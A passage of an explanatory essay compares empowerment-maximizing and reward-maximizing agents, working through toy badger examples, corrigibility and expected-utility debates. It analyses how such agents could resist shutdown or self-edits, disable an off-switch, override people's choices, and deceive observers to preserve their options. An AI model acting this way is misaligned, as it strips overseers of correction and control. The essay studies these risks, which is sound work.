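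A reward designer can also choose such a function deliberately. If the agent gets a reward of -1 for each step it is on and 0 while it is off, it will prefer to be off. Empowerment can't be negative, and a lasting off-state has zero empowerment, so that state always has the lowest possible score. An empowerment maximizer will avoid it whenever it can keep more than one outcome open.

Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi connect reward-maximizing and empowerment-maximizing agents in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025). They study a version of AIXI, an idealized reward maximizer that considers every computable environment, and show that one term in its objective can be read as a form of empowerment. They argue that such an agent would seek power both as a means to reward and as a direct result of maximizing empowerment. If they are right, reward and empowerment differ less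 for very capable agents than Ringstrom's titles suggest, and the two objectives raise similar concerns about power-seeking.

A reward function can help designers keep an agent open to shutdown. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates a reward maximizer in a toy universe with a button that changes what the agent is supposed to do. The agent has an incentive to protect its reward function, so it avoids building successors with materially different rewards and acts to block physical processes that would corrupt its own. This protection extends to the part of the reward function that applies after the button press, so in a suitable design the agent also protects the instructions for its own shutdown. Ringstrom's agent has no reward function to protect or to hold such instructions. It would still have a reason to resist some changes to itself. For example, if it can foresee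 that an edit will remove half its possible outcomes, the edit counts as a loss of 1 bit under the formula.

Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) reports a proof by Abel, who co-wrote *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, that no agent can maximize both empowerment and *plasticity*. Plasticity is how far an agent's observations can influence its actions. People correct an agent by giving it new observations, such as an instruction to stop, so a correctable agent needs some plasticity. The theorem doesn't show how much plasticity an agent like Ringstrom's would give up.

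### Maximizing human empowerment instead

One response to the risk that an agent will seek control for itself is to have it maximize people's empowerment instead. The forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* defends this idea, arguing that much of what people value, including knowledge, status, curiosity and even fun, either serves empowerment or is a form of it. If so, an AI system could do a great deal of good by giving people more control over their own futures, without needing a complete list of human values.

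The main objection is that people also want things that reduce their options, and often want options so that they can eventually use them up. The essay partly concedes this with the "almost" in its title. It points out that organisms that valued only empowerment would never mate, and it treats sexual attraction, love and altruism as separate drives. Suppose new parents want to spend their savings on a year at home with their baby, which cuts their possible futures from 16 to 4. An AI system that maximized their empowerment would count this as a loss of 2 bits and try to talk them out of it, or prevent it.

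Human empowerment doesn't guarantee that people can turn the system off, either. Suppose a person has 64 possible outcomes with the system's help, one of which is switching it off, and would have 8 without it. Disabling the switch removes one of the 64 outcomes, which reduces the person's empowerment by about 0.02 bits. Switching the system off reduces it by 3 bits. By this calculation, the system should disable the switch if the chance of someone using it is above about 0.8 percent. A designer could give the switch special protection, but would have to justify it by something other than the number of bits.

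### The 2023 project on deception

An agent that wants to keep its options open may also gain from hiding its intentions. Ringstrom's 2023 fellowship project concerned this kind of behavior, though the public summary does not mention shutdown.

According to Nora and Dusan, the project started with the problem of how an observer can infer an agent's intentions from its movements. The plan was to use *linearly solvable Markov decision processes*, a class of planning problems with unusually simple solutions. For each possible target, the observer needs only a *desirability function*, which indicates how good each state is for reaching that target, and a prior, the target's probability before any movement. The observer can then calculate which policy probably produced the path.

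For example, suppose an observer thinks the badger is equally likely to be heading for the lake or the honey. A badger heading for the lake goes left at a junction 80 percent of the time, and one heading for the honey does so 20 percent of the time. After one left turn, the observer should think there is an 80 percent chance that the badger is heading for the lake, and after a second, a 94 percent chance. A badger that wanted the honey and could predict this reasoning might take a detour to the left to mislead the observer.

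The project aimed to construct *meta-cost functions* for deceptive control and to identify the main components an agent needs to deceive. The example suggests at least two: a model of how the observer interprets behavior, and an objective that depends on the observer's beliefs. The link to empowerment appears only as a "potential connection" in the project's title. One plausible link is that an observer who learned the agent's intentions might restrict it, so misleading the observer would preserve the agent's options. The summary reports no results.

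Reward maximizers can learn to deceive too. Schulz et al. (2023), in *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, studied a simple game in which a buyer's actions send signals to a seller, and each models the other's reasoning. Buyers who maximized reward learned to reduce the mutual information between their preferences and their actions, and sellers learned to reinterpret or ignore the signals. Empowerment also uses mutual information, but between an agent's actions and their outcomes, so an agent could keep control over outcomes while its actions reveal little about its preferences.

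Recognizing deception also requires defining it. *Honesty is the best policy*, by Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues, defines it for games with an explicit causal structure. In their experiments, language models have the goal of being evaluated as truthful, so a model can do well by convincing the evaluator, whether or not what it says is true. Ringstrom's project approached deception through planning. The same knowledge of how observers infer intentions could help people detect a deceptive agent or help the agent deceive them.

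## Whether removing reward makes a different kind of agent

Empowerment maximizers and reward maximizers may both resist being switched off. By Ringstrom's definition, though, a standard reward maximizer may not be an agent at all. Ringstrom and Schrater reserve the word "agent" for systems that can work out the "functional significance" of things for their own structure and treat it as a reason to act. They add that reinforcement learning systems lack this capacity by design, a point they credit to Ringstrom's earlier work. The argument has three premises:

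1. An agent works out what things mean for a system built the way it is, and acts on the result as a reason.
2. A reward-trained system receives its values and cannot ask why they matter.
3. Organisms can do what the first premise describes, so reward-trained systems lack something that organisms have.

Ringstrom and Schrater do not state the third premise outright, but they call their theory of value "naturalistic" and offer it for studying animal intelligence. According to SensorimotorAI, Ringstrom's 2025 talk used Stoffel, a honey badger famous for escaping from enclosures, to show the kind of reasoning agents need when they don't get a reward for every step.

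### Acting for a reason

Ringstrom and Schrater use the key to a locked door as their example of a reason. The agent compares its empowerment with and without the key, and can tell from its world-model that any gain comes from opening the door.

A reward maximizer that plans with a world-model can make the same comparison. If the only honey is behind the door, it can value the key for opening the door, just as the empowerment maximizer can. But the reward maximizer ultimately values opening the door because it leads to honey, which a designer decided is worth 10, while the empowerment maximizer ultimately values it because it makes more outcomes possible.

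An agent can also take account of its own structure without giving up reward. In *Modeling intrinsic motivation as reflective planning*, Xiang and Gershman explain why people try to improve themselves. They include internal states, such as competence, in the model that a person plans with. Suppose a badger has time to try ten jars, opens half of them, and gets a reward of 10 for each one it opens, so its expected reward is 50. If practice takes up the time of two jars but raises its success rate to 90 percent, its expected reward rises to 72, which gives it a reason to practice even though practice itself earns no reward.

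### Whether reward-trained systems simply receive their values

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* (2026), Chandra Sripada argues for something close to the second premise. Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. The agent may end up with grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which path leads to the cheese. But it can't knowingly choose grapes over cheese unless it makes a mistake. Learning won't change this, because the reward function is the standard for successful learning. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is not truly responsible for the bad things it does.

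Sripada considers several ways out. Putting the agent in a larger world doesn't help, and adding randomness only makes it unpredictable. If a designer let the agent learn its reward function, a fixed higher-order reward would still have to determine which functions count as better. Sripada also argues that experience wouldn't correct a bad reward function in the way that evidence corrects a person's first guess about a probability, because the reward function corresponds to the rule that scores guesses for accuracy, which evidence doesn't change.

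This reasoning applies well to an agent that solves the Bellman equation exactly, but less clearly to trained neural networks, which may not aim at reward at all. *Reward is not the optimization target* counts a system as a reward optimizer only if it would reliably, for example, skip eating pizza to get the reward, and argues that common training methods need not produce such a system. Alexander Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout and whose power-seeking theorems came up earlier, compares reward to a setting that controls how strongly each training example changes the network. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* similarly argues that agents that plan ahead generally try to achieve something, but generally not the maximum reward signal.

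de Font Reaulx identifies two conflicting demands on whatever plays the role of reward in humans. It should be simple enough to match innate signals that drive learning, and it should also be what a person ultimately tries to achieve. The second premise assumes that one thing does both jobs. If a network has instead received a long series of corrections, its values depend on what those corrections built, and so does its ability to work out why something matters.

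Ringstrom and Schrater concede that reward training could in principle produce structures like theirs. They also mention that researchers have already observed compositional structure in recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* identifies an empowerment term in the objective of an idealized reward maximizer, which also suggests that reward training could produce the capacity. "By design" can therefore mean that nobody builds the capacity in, but that doesn't rule out training producing it.

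### Whether installed empowerment is any different

Sripada also discusses an agent rewarded for doing whatever morality requires. The agent has to work out what morality requires, and can revise its principles as it reasons. It might start out willing to deceive people for its own benefit and then reject deception. But a designer could equally have rewarded it for doing whatever its selfish interests require. It could then reason the same way about deception, but the conclusion would not motivate it.

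Sripada doesn't apply this argument to empowerment, but it fits. Suppose cheese would leave an agent with 8 possible outcomes and grapes with 16. An empowerment maximizer chooses grapes, and will switch to cheese if the world changes and cheese offers more. But it can't knowingly choose the food that leaves it with fewer outcomes, however good that food is in other ways, because the designer who installed the formula already decided that it would choose the food with more.

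A defender of Ringstrom could reply that empowerment is less arbitrary than cheese, since an agent with no influence over its future can't pursue anything. That makes empowerment useful as a means, but in Ringstrom and Schrater's formula it is an end. Money is also useful for almost any purpose, and this doesn't justify wanting it for its own sake. The designer does have less to specify, because the agent calculates the value of water, keys and passports from its own situation, but the agent can't use the formula to question whether empowerment is worth pursuing.

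### Where organisms get their values

Organisms don't choose their starting values either. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) trace the rewards of artificial systems to engineers and those of animals to evolution. They suggest that an animal might revise its rewards during its life. Patterns of brain activity, some of them representing reward functions, could copy themselves with variations and compete as organisms do. They admit that such mechanisms are hypothetical. They also argue that evolution alone can't explain what makes something an agent, and look for the answer in the thermodynamics of how living things sustain and copy themselves.

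*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) also starts from physics. It holds that living systems maximize entropy, roughly the variety of states they may occupy, under constraints that play a "reward-like role", and that the same principle appears to describe the evolution of the physical universe. If so, the principle alone can't distinguish living systems from nonliving ones.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that the important difference is that organisms are vulnerable and can die. In much of reinforcement learning, an agent that reaches a terminal state starts again. They propose agents that can't restart and whose sensors, decision rules and limbs are parts of the world that can be damaged. Things would matter to such an agent because of what it needs to keep going, without anyone assigning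 them a value. They expect it to seek empowerment, and to protect other agents' options when its own future depends on them. But they set this out within reinforcement learning, so in their view an artificial agent can have something at stake without giving up reward.

Ringstrom's badger can die, but it is barely embodied in this sense. In the 2025 equations, a badger about to die of thirst plans as well as a healthy one, because thirst affects the simulated body and not the planner. Barandiaran and Rama set a similarly demanding standard in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, where they ground goals in how an organism maintains itself and connect even its most basic movements to that activity. The badger would probably not meet their standard, because its body and planning rule both come from a programmer.

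Sripada's work raises a different problem for the third premise. Sripada finds it plausible that humans are reinforcement learning agents, though the question is still open. If they are, then either humans lack the capacity in Ringstrom's definition or a reward-based agent can have it.

### The dispute over expected utility

Some people in AI safety think of expected utility maximization as the limit that agents approach as they become more capable and consistent. An expected utility maximizer chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest probability-weighted utility. A post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, argues that Ringstrom's 2022 paper proves this idea wrong. The paper's abstract makes the narrower claim that Ringstrom's agent has no reward signal and does not maximize reward.

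A commenter called particlemania replied that "rewards and utilities are different concepts". Someone can deny that agents need reward and still believe that idealized agents maximize expected utility.

The poster answered that the paper's passage about the 999-coin limit uses "value function" as a synonym for "utility function", so its criticism covers both. The poster also argued that an agent that always seeks empowerment cannot be described as maximizing some quantity over its lifetime, because the sum of empowerment over time is not a sensible measure of information. But the poster, who had not yet read the full paper, conceded that such agents may still converge on the same instrumental aims as utility maximizers, which are aims that help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation.

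Another participant had a more modest reason for using expected utility. An advanced agent may be able to rewrite itself, and this participant knew of no other way to describe an agent that seemed less likely to break down if that happened. Showing that an agent can work without reward does not address this concern.

The reply about concepts is correct. Rewards arrive step by step, and the agent maximizes their total. A utility function scores outcomes, which can be final states or whole histories, so nothing has to accumulate. The objection in the coin passage applies to totals that keep growing when the player can't carry any more coins. A utility function can avoid this by giving 1,000 coins the same score as 999.

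### What the equations settle

Ringstrom and Schrater do not discuss this exchange, but their formulas settle part of it. The rewriting below is not theirs. In the feasibility equation, let r = f_g f_c and γ = (1 − f_g) f_c. Then

κ(x) = maxₐ [ r(x, a) + γ(x, a) Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′) ]

This is a Bellman equation. The reward r is the chance of succeeding now, and γ is a discount factor that varies with the state and action. Suppose a badger tries to take honey from a hive. Each attempt has an 80 percent chance of getting the honey and, independently, a 10 percent chance of a fatal sting. If the badger fails but survives, it can try again. The chance of getting the honey safely on any attempt is 0.72, and the chance of having to try again is 0.18. The chance of eventually getting the honey safely is therefore κ = 0.72 + 0.18κ, or about 0.88. A reward maximizer that receives a reward of 0.72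 per attempt, with a discount factor of 0.18, calculates the same value.

The planner also maximizes expected utility. If every history in which the agent meets its goal before violating a constraint has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0, then the expected utility is the probability of success, κ. Feasibility therefore fits the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) aims to specify exactly what the hypothesis requires of a goal.

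The planner's tie-breaking rule doesn't quite fit expected utility theory. The planner takes the fastest of equally feasible plans, but it never gives up any feasibility to save time. The theory's continuity axiom requires some gamble between success in three steps and failure to be exactly as good as certain success in nine steps. No such gamble exists for this planner, because it prefers the slower certain success to any risk of failure. This matters little in practice, because with finitely many states and actions, an expected utility maximizer with a small enough penalty for slow successes makes the same choices.

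Choosing plans by empowerment gain amounts to maximizing the expected empowerment of the end state. For a fixed world-model, this is expected utility maximization with empowerment as the utility.

The poster's objection about lifetimes is still partly right. An agent's gains in empowerment add up to its final empowerment minus its initial empowerment, so an agent that goes from 3 bits to 5, then to 4, then to 6 has gained 3 bits. But every mortal agent ends with zero. If it starts with 3 bits, its lifetime total is −3 whatever it does, so this total can't guide its choices. The formula covers one choice at a time, not how successive choices fit together. An agent that reconsiders halfway through a plan looks further into the future than it did at the start, so it may abandon the plan without having learned anything new. Each of the agent's choices maximizes expected utility, but its choices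 over a lifetime need not follow from a single plan.

One can still find a utility function for the agent's whole lifetime, but only because a utility function over trajectories can be fitted to any agent's behavior, as a comment in the forum discussion *Utility functions that are a function of time (or other context)* points out. A badger that runs in circles until it starves is maximizing a utility function that gives 1 to running in circles and 0 to everything else. The label "expected utility maximizer" is therefore very little help on its own in predicting what an agent will do. Knowing that the utility is empowerment helps much more, including in predicting which gambles the agent will take with its life.

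Ringstrom and Schrater write that their solutions do not correspond directly to solutions to the standard equations, except in the earlier case where moves never fail and the value function just measures the distance to a goal. This is compatible with the rewriting above, because they compare complete solutions, including the option kernels, while the rewriting covers only κ. They also describe their algorithm as a form of *value iteration*, the standard way to solve Bellman equations, and note that control theorists had already developed Bellman equations for reaching goals while avoiding constraints.

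The kernels are a real difference. The hive's value is 0.88 under either description, but the kernel also gives the probabilities that the badger succeeds on the first attempt (0.72), succeeds on the second (0.13), or eventually dies (0.12). Ringstrom and Schrater point out that such probabilities reconstructed from a reward maximizer's policy may not add up to 1, because the policy may let the agent wander forever without reaching a rewarded or penalized state.

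Empowerment also changes how an agent's values respond to learning. Suppose a badger discovers that it can use a log to cross a river. An empowerment maximizer will start to value the log even if nothing on the other side carries a reward, while a reward maximizer will value it only if there is a reward there, such as honey. The empowerment maximizer's utilities depend on its world-model, so a table of each state's utility goes out of date whenever the agent learns something relevant. The rule that produces the table stays the same, but a designer who knows the rule still can't list in advance everything the agent will come to value.
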